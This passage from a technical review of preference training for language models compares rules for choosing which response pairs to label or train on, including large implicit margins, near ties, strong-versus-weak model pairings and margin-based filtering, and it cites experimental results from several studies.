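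So the policy made many confident mistakes, and the rule selected them. The updates were probably larger than for ties, and systematic disagreement was probably much larger too. Yet these pairs produced the worst policies, so a large update isn't necessarily useful.

There are at least three possible reasons, all untested. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to the pairs it is already confident about. Second, if the policy is 95% confident on wide-gap pairs but right 63% of the time, training on the labels makes it less confident on average. This lowers its implicit margins and moves it back towards the reference model, which could undo part of the earlier preference training. Third, the policy made more mistakes on the near ties, though less confident ones. PairRM disagreed with it on about 45% of near ties, compared with 37% to 39% of wide-gap pairs.

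Poor labels are a less likely reason. When PairRM is both the annotator and the judge, its preferences are correct by definition, and selecting the pairs with the largest margins still gave the worst results.

The same agreement rates are a reason for caution about methods that let the policy label its own pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) measures the policy's uncertainty by its predicted probability and trains on pseudo-labels taken from the policy's own predictions. If Yang and colleagues had let their policy label its largest-margin pairs, more than a third of the labels would have contradicted the annotator. The damage might be limited, because a pseudo-label always agrees with the policy and so gets little weight when the policy is confident (only 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95).

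### Did confident mistakes cause the gain?

Muldrew and colleagues checked whether their rule finds confident mistakes by comparing the policy's predictions with GPT-4's choices on the pairs that each rule had selected. Random selection gave a fairly even spread of confidence, while the pairs with the largest margins included many on which the policy was confidently wrong. This confirms that the rule finds such pairs, but not that they caused the policy's improvement. To show that, the team would have had to compare training on the confident mistakes with training on the confident correct predictions that the rule also selects.

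Their training procedure complicates the explanation, because they reset the policy to the reference model after each round, which sets every implicit margin back to zero. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that every pair then has a weight of exactly one half. A pair that the rule selected as a confident mistake therefore starts the next training run with the same weight as any other pair, and the large first update in the original argument does not happen. The pair can gain weight again if the older labels lead the policy back to the same mistake.

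In an appendix experiment that comes closer to that argument, Muldrew and colleagues kept the policy's weights from round to round and made a single gradient update on each new batch, so a confident mistake did enter training with a weight close to one. On IMDB, over three seeds, selecting the pairs with the largest margins again did significantly better than random selection, so the gain does not depend on resetting the policy. They did not report this variant for TLDR.

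### Two later tests of large margins

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that selects pairs by their gradients and uses the method of Muldrew and colleagues as a baseline. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions from the WebGPT dataset. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and each method selected 50. Reward models trained on human preferences labelled the pairs and scored the final responses.

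The large-margin method performed well with Gemma-2B but worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B, where it was strong in the first round on both tasks and weak later. Lin and colleagues attribute this decline to the policy's implicit rewards becoming more accurate. Early in training, the policy often ranks large-margin pairs incorrectly, so labels can correct it. After more training, its ranking of these pairs is usually correct and the label adds little.

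This explanation is reasonable for the later rounds but does not easily account for the first. Their policy also starts out identical to the reference model, so the rule cannot use the margin to rank pairs in that round. An early advantage would have to come from another part of the method, such as its use of text entropy, or from chance. The evaluation used only 100 prompts per task, so chance is a real possibility.

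*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests the two-step version of the rule, with entropy first and then the margin, on a larger scale and with newer models. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each was first trained to imitate the preferred responses in its dataset, then trained for 625 steps on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. The annotator was either one of three reward models or a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and the same annotator judged how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

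Across the 27 combinations of task, annotator and policy, large-margin selection had the higher average win rate in 10 and random selection in 17. The study describes the difference as negligible, but random selection won all six comparisons that used GPT-5 models as annotators, some by a lot. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, the win rates were 0.85 for random selection and 0.66 for large-margin selection. For Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, with the full GPT-5 as annotator, they were 0.55 and 0.49, so training on large-margin pairs did not improve on the starting policy.

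The large-margin rule did prevent some failures. The study also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether policies kept their general abilities. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness, random selection lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another. With large margins, accuracy changed by less than half a point. In a particularly bad case, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from about 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 test responses were empty. The reward model still rated the policy above its starting point more than 70% of the time.

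Each of these averages comes from three seeds, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which suggests that one or two runs collapsed while the others were fine. Large margins did not always help. With one reward model, Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions lost an average of 9.4 points under large-margin selection but gained 1.1 under random selection. Across all combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points in six with random selection and in three with large margins. A few unlucky seeds could account for that difference, so it is weak evidence that large margins make training more stable.

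If the effect is real, small updates could explain it. A policy that already ranks most of its wide-margin pairs correctly will learn little from their labels, which would make it less likely to collapse but also less likely to improve. That would be consistent with the lower win rates when GPT-5 models are the annotators. Testing this conjecture would require knowing the agreement rate on the selected pairs.

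The large-margin rule was also slower, taking 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This is a strong objection when an AI judge supplies cheap labels. It matters much less with human experts, since the researchers in the test by Feng and colleagues needed more than seven minutes for a single comparison.

### "Certainty" and "uncertainty"

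The names of these rules make the literature hard to follow. Muldrew and colleagues call the size of the implicit margin the preference model's "certainty", and they select the pairs where it is highest. Their two-step version first selects prompts where the policy's uncertainty about what to write is high, then selects pairs where its certainty about which response is better is also high.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* calls this two-step rule "uncertainty-based", which fits the first step. But the rule selects the pairs with the widest implicit margins, so the results are evidence against choosing large margins. The study does not test near ties, although the label could easily suggest that it does.

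The "Pref Certainty" baseline in *CoAct* reverses the original rule by selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, so it tests near ties. It ended above random selection in four of six comparisons, and these results count in favor of near ties rather than the original rule.

When we correct for the names, the large-margin rule clearly succeeded only in the original study. It had mixed results in Lin and colleagues' study, did no better than random selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and did worse than random selection in Yang and colleagues' study.

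### Which differences could explain the conflict

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Muldrew and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 0.8 billion | 8 billion | 2 to 7 billion | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Preference training before selection | None | 10,000 examples | None | None |
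| Between rounds | Reset, then retrain on all labels | Continue from current policy | Continue from current policy | Continue from current policy |
| Annotator | GPT-4 | PairRM | Reward models trained on human preferences | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family |
| Candidate pool | One pair per prompt, 2,048 to 4,000 prompts per round | 28 pairs per prompt, 20,000 prompts | Three pairs per prompt, 1,000 prompts per round | Several responses per prompt, 10,000 examples per task |
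| Evaluation | GPT-4, against the starting model or human summaries | PairRM and GPT-4, against GPT-4's answers | Average reward on 100 prompts | The annotator, against the starting model, plus seven benchmarks |

Experiments have tested a few of the possible explanations. Large margins did well on IMDB even without resetting the policy, so resetting is not the reason they did well there. Yang and colleagues, for whom large margins did badly, repeated the selection with margins corrected for length. In direct comparisons, the corrected rule beat the uncorrected one 50.8% of the time within prompts and 49.5% across prompts, so response length does not explain their poor results.

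A strong AI annotator is not enough to make choosing large margins work either. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 as the annotator, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* used the GPT-5 family and found that choosing large margins did worse than random selection every time. The policies and tasks also differed, so this only rules out the annotator as the whole explanation.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the conflict arises because the large-margin method assumes a policy with no earlier preference training and a very small set of labels, where large gradients can change the policy quickly. This resembles Lin and colleagues' timing argument. Neither team tested its explanation by changing only the starting policy.

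The existing results only partly support the timing argument. On IMDB, the advantage of large margins over random shrank from 0.06 at 256 labels to 0.03 at 512 and 0.02 at 768, as the argument predicts. Random selection had already reached a win rate of 0.88, so part of that decline may be due to having less room to improve. On TLDR, the advantage grew from 0.01 at 256 labels to 0.04 at 512. The policies in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also began without preference training and still showed no consistent gain. However, they trained on many more pairs, and win rates at the end of training could hide an early advantage.

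The tasks may matter as much as the timing. Writing a positive review, the IMDB task, is close to a single-feature problem, because GPT-4's instructions put positive sentiment first and mention grammar, consistency and repetition only as further requirements. With a single feature, the most informative true margin is fairly wide, at 2.4. General instructions involve many features, and the most informative margin under Kanninen's formula is then much smaller. If this explanation is right, large margins should do best on IMDB and worst on AlpacaEval, which is roughly what happened. But the formula concerns true margins, while the selection rule uses implicit ones, and no experiment has changed the number of features while keeping the policy and the annotator fixed.

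The studies also differ in how selective they are. Muldrew and colleagues kept the top 3% of pairs on IMDB and the top 6% on TLDR. In the corpus-level experiment of Yang and colleagues, the 15,000 pairs with the largest margins made up three-quarters of the pool. The instance-level experiment took the widest of 28 pairs for every prompt and also did badly, which suggests that a more selective rule doesn't necessarily find more confident mistakes. But selecting across prompts also changes which prompts the policy learns from, so the two kinds of selectivity may have different effects.

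Finally, Muldrew and colleagues trained for 50 passes over their labels on IMDB and 70 on TLDR, while Yang and colleagues made one pass. A pair's weight changes with every pass as the policy learns, so the margin at selection describes only the start of a long training run. How this affects the comparison between large and small margins is unknown.

An experiment to settle the matter would compare training on the pairs with the largest margins, the pairs with the smallest margins, and random pairs, using the same policy for all three. It would run the comparison once starting from a policy with no preference training and once starting from a policy that had already had some, and evaluate every round. In the first run, the first batch would have to be random.

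### Predicting disagreement directly

Large margins are an indirect way to look for mistakes, because a margin measures how sure the policy is and not whether it is wrong. Vu and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the annotator's choice and look for pairs where it contradicts the policy. Their rule multiplies two factors:

|policy's probability − predicted annotator's probability| × novelty of the pair's gradient.

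The second factor is smaller if earlier labels have already moved the policy in the same direction. The first factor does not depend on whether the margin is wide or narrow. If the policy gives A a 0.97 chance of beating D and the second model also predicts 0.97, the pair has no value. If the second model predicts 0.60, the first factor is 0.37. A near tie can be equally valuable. If the policy gives A a 0.55 chance of beating B and the second model predicts 0.92, the first factor is also 0.37. A pair where both models predict 0.5 has no value, even though its label is as unpredictable as possible.

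The method is for annotators who judge each pair on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and it uses a separate predictor for each objective. It selects both the pair to label and the objective to judge it on. Vu and colleagues tested it with three policies on three datasets, collecting 300 labels from reward models in each of six rounds. In all nine combinations, it had a higher average reward than random selection and two other active methods, including Lin and colleagues' gradient method.

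Most of the differences were small. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average reward rose from 9.37 with random selection to 10.72 on a safety dataset, but only from 79.69 to 80.01 on UltraFeedback. The reported variation comes from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so it is hard to know whether a second training run would rank the methods in the same order. The comparison also left out the large-margin rule.

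One follow-up experiment by Vu and colleagues nevertheless comes close to testing large margins. They normally train the predictors on a first round of randomly chosen pairs before active selection begins, but they skipped this training in a variant with Llama-3.2-3B. An untrained predictor gives every pair a probability of 0.5, so the first factor becomes the distance between the policy's probability and 0.5, which is largest for the pairs with the widest implicit margins. The variant's first round of active selection therefore favored large margins, with a correction for novelty.

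The trained predictors gave a higher average reward than the variant in every round on all three datasets. On the safety data, the advantage was largest in the second round, when the variant selected by margin alone, and narrowed as the variant's predictors caught up. On HelpSteer, which has five objectives, the advantage started small and grew. The comparison covers only one policy, and the variant is a pure large-margin rule for only one round, but the result suggests that labels are more useful where there is some evidence that the policy is wrong than where it is merely confident.

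## Experiments that pair strong responses with weak ones

A developer can get wide gaps without computing any margin by pairing a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. The developer can then label the stronger model's response as the winner without judging the pair, and that label is usually right. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that neither response has to be good. They hypothesize that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses that are no better than its own, and then produce responses better than both.

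They first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B on a public leaderboard, then trained a stronger Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining pairs. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

Another experiment measured quality by the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged. The model learned whether to write more or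 fewer headings, but not how many, which is risky when the preferred responses also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. Its preference data combines responses from strong models with GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge, taking every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The original data raised the starting model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0, and the new pairs raised it to 63.4. When GPT-4o relabeled the new pairs, it chose the 3B model's response in 80.5% of them, and training on its labels raised the average to 62.9.

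Llama-3.2-3B was weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on a set of competition maths problems, where the starting model scored 31.2, so part of the gain in maths may have come from training on a stronger model's responses. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is a cleaner case because Llama-3.2-3B was slightly worse at it than the starting model. Training the starting model to prefer Llama-3.2-3B's responses to those of a 1B model still raised its accuracy from 76.0 to 81.5.

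### Why the difference can teach

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct weights. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%.

Two teachers label every case, and a student trains to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. Cases on which the teachers agree have no effect. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction

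θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the better and the worse teacher, scaled to the same length. The better teacher is closer to the correct direction, so the difference always points partly that way, however poor both teachers are.

The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors, which can prevent the student from improving if they line up with its own errors. But in a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

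The improvement can be tiny. If the errors of the student and both teachers are all perpendicular to each other, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2%, and with longer training it falls towards 57%, below both teachers. But if the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel, and the student can reach about 87%. That would be a reason to take both responses from the same family of models, as Geng and colleagues do. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with each pair's weight fixed throughout training, so it doesn't predict how far a language model will improve.

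### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 5 and used the ratings to calculate the average gap for each pairing. Wider gaps gave better policies up to about 0.55 points, and then the results levelled off.

Training the policy to prefer 72B responses over either 32B or 14B responses made it worse than its starting point. The probability of both responses in a pair fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect this drop is harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because the policy learns to avoid good text. A narrow gap between two excellent responses may therefore be worse than a similar gap between two mediocre ones.

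The stronger model in a pair can also be worse on a quality that nobody checked. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5B model. Training on this pair lowered the policy's average score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on reasoning. They trained an 8B Nemotron model on maths problems, taking every rejected response from a 3B model and varying the model that wrote the preferred one. Using stronger models for the preferred responses hardly changed the results in maths but steadily improved them in science and coding. The quality of the preferred responses rose along with the quality gap, so either could explain the improvement.

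In a separate test, Lee and colleagues sorted responses by whether the final answer was correct. Training a model to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones raised average maths accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Every other combination also produced a gain, even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones, so some of the benefit of preference training on these problems doesn't depend on ranking the final answers correctly. The reasoning in the preferred responses may still have been better, or training on such text may help regardless of the labels.

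### The cost of always using the same two models

When the same model always wins, any habit that distinguishes it from the loser also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and a share p_r of the smaller model's, the chance of identifying the winner from that feature alone is

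½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model used headings in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%, you could pick the winner from headings alone 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models would not lower that rate.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset for OLMo 2, an open model, and generated new responses with five fixed pairs of models. Training on the original dataset, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.80 points. Training on the new responses lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

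The larger model wrote the longer response in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length, but formatting could still identify the winner. On answers to GSM8K problems, a classifier that saw only formatting scored 0.83 at separating winners from losers for one pair of OLMo models and 1 for another pair of models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

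Using more models helped even without a judge. The team ranked nine models by their benchmark results and always marked the higher-ranked model's response as preferred. For three of the four policies they trained, this gave larger gains than fixed pairs. With Gemma 2 2B, for example, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, though it was still smaller than with the original data.

Geng and colleagues got better results with a fixed pair on a larger OLMo 2 model. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, matching the score from training on that model's original preference data. Response length may explain part of the difference. In their Tülu 3 experiment with the same two Qwen models, the preferred responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so the policy could not do well simply by writing longer responses. The studies also trained policies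 of different sizes.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, with pairs from models that answer questions by searching for information. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B model's responses to a 3B model's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer.

### Thirty models and one pair per prompt

ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues' system, also looks for wide gaps but draws its responses from many models. For each prompt, 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write one response. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts a score and an uncertainty for each response, a selection rule picks two responses, and a language model judges them. The ensemble retrains after every 64 prompts.

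The judge, Qwen3-235B, rates each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. For each rating, the team averages the five possible values, weighted by the judge's probability for each. This eliminates ties, which occurred in 14.7% of test pairs when the judge wrote a whole number instead. The judge is also one of the 30 models that write responses, so it may favour its own style.

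The selection rules use an interval around each predicted score, from

l = score − w × uncertainty to u = score + w × uncertainty,

where w sets the width. With w = 1, the intervals in the running example are 1.8 to 2.2 for A, 1.5 to 2.1 for B, −0.6 to 1.4 for C and −1.8 to −1.2 for D. Two of the rules, double Thompson sampling and DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling), draw a random score for each response from its interval.

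| Rule | Responses it selects | Choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | All six pairs equally likely |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | A with B, C or D |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all responses, after the judge has rated every one | A-D, if the judge agrees with the predicted scores |
| DeltaQwen | Those of Qwen3-32B (always preferred) and Qwen3-0.6B, with no judge | Depends on which models wrote them |
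| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain chance of winning | B-C |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | The highest in one random draw and a different response that is highest in another | A-B |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case and its most dangerous rival | A-B |
| DRTS | The highest in one random draw and the lowest in another | A-D (81%) or B-D (19%) |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest possible margin within the intervals | A-D |

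MaxMin and DeltaQwen are the two wide-gap selection rules that need no predictions. The team's own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to find equally wide gaps while the judge rates only two responses per prompt.

DeltaUCB maximises u₁ − l₂, the margin if the first response is as good as its interval allows and the second is as bad. InfoMax maximises

σ(u₁ − l₂) − σ(l₁ − u₂),

the difference between the first response's best-case and worst-case chances of winning.

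| Pair | Explicit margin | Largest possible margin (DeltaUCB) | Range of the chance of winning | Width of the range (InfoMax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.24 |
| A-C | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.60 to 0.94 | 0.34 |
| A-D | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.03 |
| B-C | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 0.41 |
| B-D | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.04 |
| C-D | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.32 |

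DeltaUCB selects the pair with the widest explicit margin here, but it doesn't always do so. The team found that w = 2 worked best for DPO. At that setting, A-D, B-D and C-D all tie at 4.5, because C might be as good as A or B. With wider intervals, DeltaUCB selects C-D.

InfoMax selects B-C, which is neither the closest pair nor the widest. It ranks all six pairs in the same order as D-optimal selection, so its results are evidence about choosing uncertain pairs. DTS and MaxMinLCB select the near tie A-B, but only because A and B are the two best candidates. If C and D were nearly tied instead, neither rule would select them. No rule in the study simply selects the closest pair, so the study does not test that strategy.

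### What the rules gained

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained the starting model from the Tülu 3 experiments with DPO on each dataset, and separately trained a reward model. The downstream mean is the average gain on four benchmarks: GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval (instructions whose results a program can check) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). RewardBench 2 tests reward models. All gains are on a scale from 0 to 1.

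| Rule | Downstream mean | Mean without AlpacaEval 2 | RewardBench 2 | Judge's average rating, preferred | Judge's average rating, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
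| DTS | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

With DPO, all four wide-gap rules far outperformed the others. The preferred responses had the same average rating under DRTS and the UltraFeedback rule, but the rejected ones were much worse under DRTS, and its downstream gain was more than three times as large. With 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000.

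DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, but the rejected responses were almost as good as the preferred ones. This resembles Geng and colleagues' 72B-over-32B pairing, which made the same starting model worse. Noisy labels are an unlikely cause, because the judge's ratings were fixed. InfoMax, by contrast, mostly selected responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict, so its preferred responses were the worst of any rule. Its poor result with DPO could come from these weak preferred responses, the narrow gap, or both.

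The results for reward models are less clear. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise, so InfoMax tied with both random selection and DRTS. In the main experiment, DeltaUCB was clearly ahead of all three. But when the team repeated selection and training with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, both about the same as the result from the single run of random selection. The team had tuned the rules separately for DPO and reward models, so the repeated runs may have used settings that did not suit reward models.

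Results on three other sets of prompts support DeltaUCB more strongly, since it produced a better reward model than random selection on all three, by 0.02 to 0.04. Both new rules also kept their downstream advantage on every set of prompts. In the repeated runs, the downstream gains still averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

DeltaQwen had the largest downstream gain but produced by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in its data. The analysis by Curci and colleagues suggests that a reward model trained on such data could learn to recognise Qwen3-32B's style instead of quality, which would help little in judging responses from other models. DRTS and DeltaUCB may have a milder version of the problem, since the smallest models in their pool supply many of the rejected responses.

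### What the gains depend on

Wide gaps improved general answers and truthfulness much more than maths or following precise instructions. More than half of the downstream gain from each wide-gap rule comes from the general instructions in AlpacaEval 2, where DRTS raised the score from 0.083 to 0.342. AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA together account for 84% of DRTS's advantage over random selection. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS moves slightly ahead of DeltaQwen, and MaxMin's advantage over random selection falls from 0.065 to 0.016.

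The gains also depend on having weak models in the pool. In a separate test, DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models but only 0.017 with the 15 largest. It gained 0.073 with the 15 smallest and 0.090 with just the five largest and five smallest. A developer who samples every response from one policy may not have such wide gaps to choose from, so these results may not carry over to ordinary preference training.

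A pool of this kind also takes a lot of compute. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU hours, and judging them took another 600. DRTS and DeltaUCB need ratings for only two responses in 30, so they would reduce judging to about 40 GPU hours but leave generation time unchanged. Needing fewer ratings matters much more when people provide them.

The training algorithm made a bigger difference than the selection rule in some comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the training with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. IPO maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO uses length-normalised probabilities and no reference model. The table gives the downstream means.

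| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Random selection with SimPO did better than any rule with DPO. The advantage of DRTS over random selection was 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. In the team's tests with several seeds, the standard deviation for SimPO was also 0.015, so its advantage there could be due to chance. With SimPO, the UltraFeedback rule matched DRTS exactly, although it chose pairs with much narrower quality gaps.

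Random selection still needed large datasets to reach these results, while DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to their best results with far fewer pairs. Wide gaps are therefore most useful when labels are scarce or the developer has to use DPO. With InfoMax and IPO, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

### Whether to reject the very worst response

If the scores of a model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed, the gap between the best and the worst averages 2.3 standard deviations with five responses and 5.5 with 200. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether widening the gap keeps improving the policy.

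The experiment used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model scored them, and the model was then trained with DPO on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Unlike in ActiveUltraFeedback, all the responses came from the model being trained. On AlpacaEval 2, none of the four models improved steadily as more responses were sampled, and most eventually got worse.

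To find better pairs, the team sampled 200 responses per prompt and kept seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. In most cases, the best pairing used the response two standard deviations above the mean as the preferred one and the response two standard deviations below as the rejected one. With this pairing, the instruction-tuned Llama model won 48.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, about three percentage points more than when the best response was paired with the worst.

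Small gaps gave poor results. The same model had a win rate of only 34.6% when trained to prefer a response two standard deviations above the mean over a response one standard deviation above it. Yang and colleagues had found that small margins worked best, also with a Llama-3-8B model, but they measured the implicit margin.

Best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but did not give the best results, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to them. A low loss also means that DPO gives these pairs small weights, so the policy has little left to learn from them.

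Their solution is to prefer the best of all the responses and reject the worst of only five random ones. With this rule, results improved fairly steadily as the team sampled more responses, up to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for the instruction-tuned Llama model. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, though, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so the rejected responses are noticeably better than those rejected in the pairing that did best.

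With 400 responses per prompt, this rule gave the Llama model a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best-versus-worst. But another team had reported 48.2% for best-versus-worst with only five responses, so the extra 395 responses added less than one percentage point. The new rule mostly prevents the harm from sampling too many responses.

Using the worst response as the rejected one did less harm in ActiveUltraFeedback. MaxMin gained 0.111 with DPO, about the same as the 0.114 that DRTS averaged over five seeds, even though MaxMin's rejected responses had lower ratings. The worst of 30 responses from different models may be just a small model's poor attempt, whereas the worst of 200 from a single policy may be a failure that the policy would rarely repeat.

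## Studies that filter pairs already labelled

Other teams have tested how margins affect training by using public datasets whose pairs are already labelled. They train on only the pairs within some range of margins and compare the result with training on a random subset or the whole dataset. These experiments measure which existing pairs make good training data, so they give only indirect evidence about which new pairs to label.

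A filter can also use the sign of the margin. If an annotator preferred D to A in the running example, the signed explicit margin would be −3.5. A negative margin means that either the annotator made a mistake or the reward model is wrong about the two responses. The filtering studies differ most in how they treat pairs with negative margins.

### Labels that contradict the reward model

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, shuffling the data differently for each. They averaged the ten signed margins for each pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

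GPT-4 also labelled the held-out pairs, which the team sorted by average margin into groups of 500. It agreed with the original label on 16% of the pairs with the lowest margins, 54% of those with margins near zero and 96% of those with the highest. In one pair with a margin near zero, a user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for.

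The team next trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other six tenths were useful, but the highest was not the best. Its training loss soon approached zero while its validation loss rose, which the team attributes to surface patterns in the data. Soft labels improved the result considerably.

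Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths also helped, but this doesn't prove that those labels were mistakes. They contradict the ten models' preferences, so a new model trained on them learns roughly the opposite of what the ten models learned. Flipping them removes that conflict, which would probably help even if the original labels were sincere minority preferences. GPT-4's judgments are more independent evidence of mistakes, although they may reflect different criteria from the annotators'. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time, so many sincere labels could have negative margins.

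### Filters that keep large margins

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs with the largest explicit margins in absolute value. They argue that a single label overstates the evidence. If the better response would win a share p of repeated judgements, the ideal loss would give it a weight of p, but the ordinary loss gives the recorded winner a weight of one. By their formula, the resulting error is smallest when p is high and similar across pairs.

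The formula multiplies two averages as if they were independent, but both depend on the margin. For a single pair whose better response wins, the squared error is (1 − p)²m², where m is the margin. This is 0.008 for A-B and 0.011 for A-D, and it peaks at 0.078 when the margin is about 1.3. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer A-D to A-B, and the case for this filter depends on the experiments.

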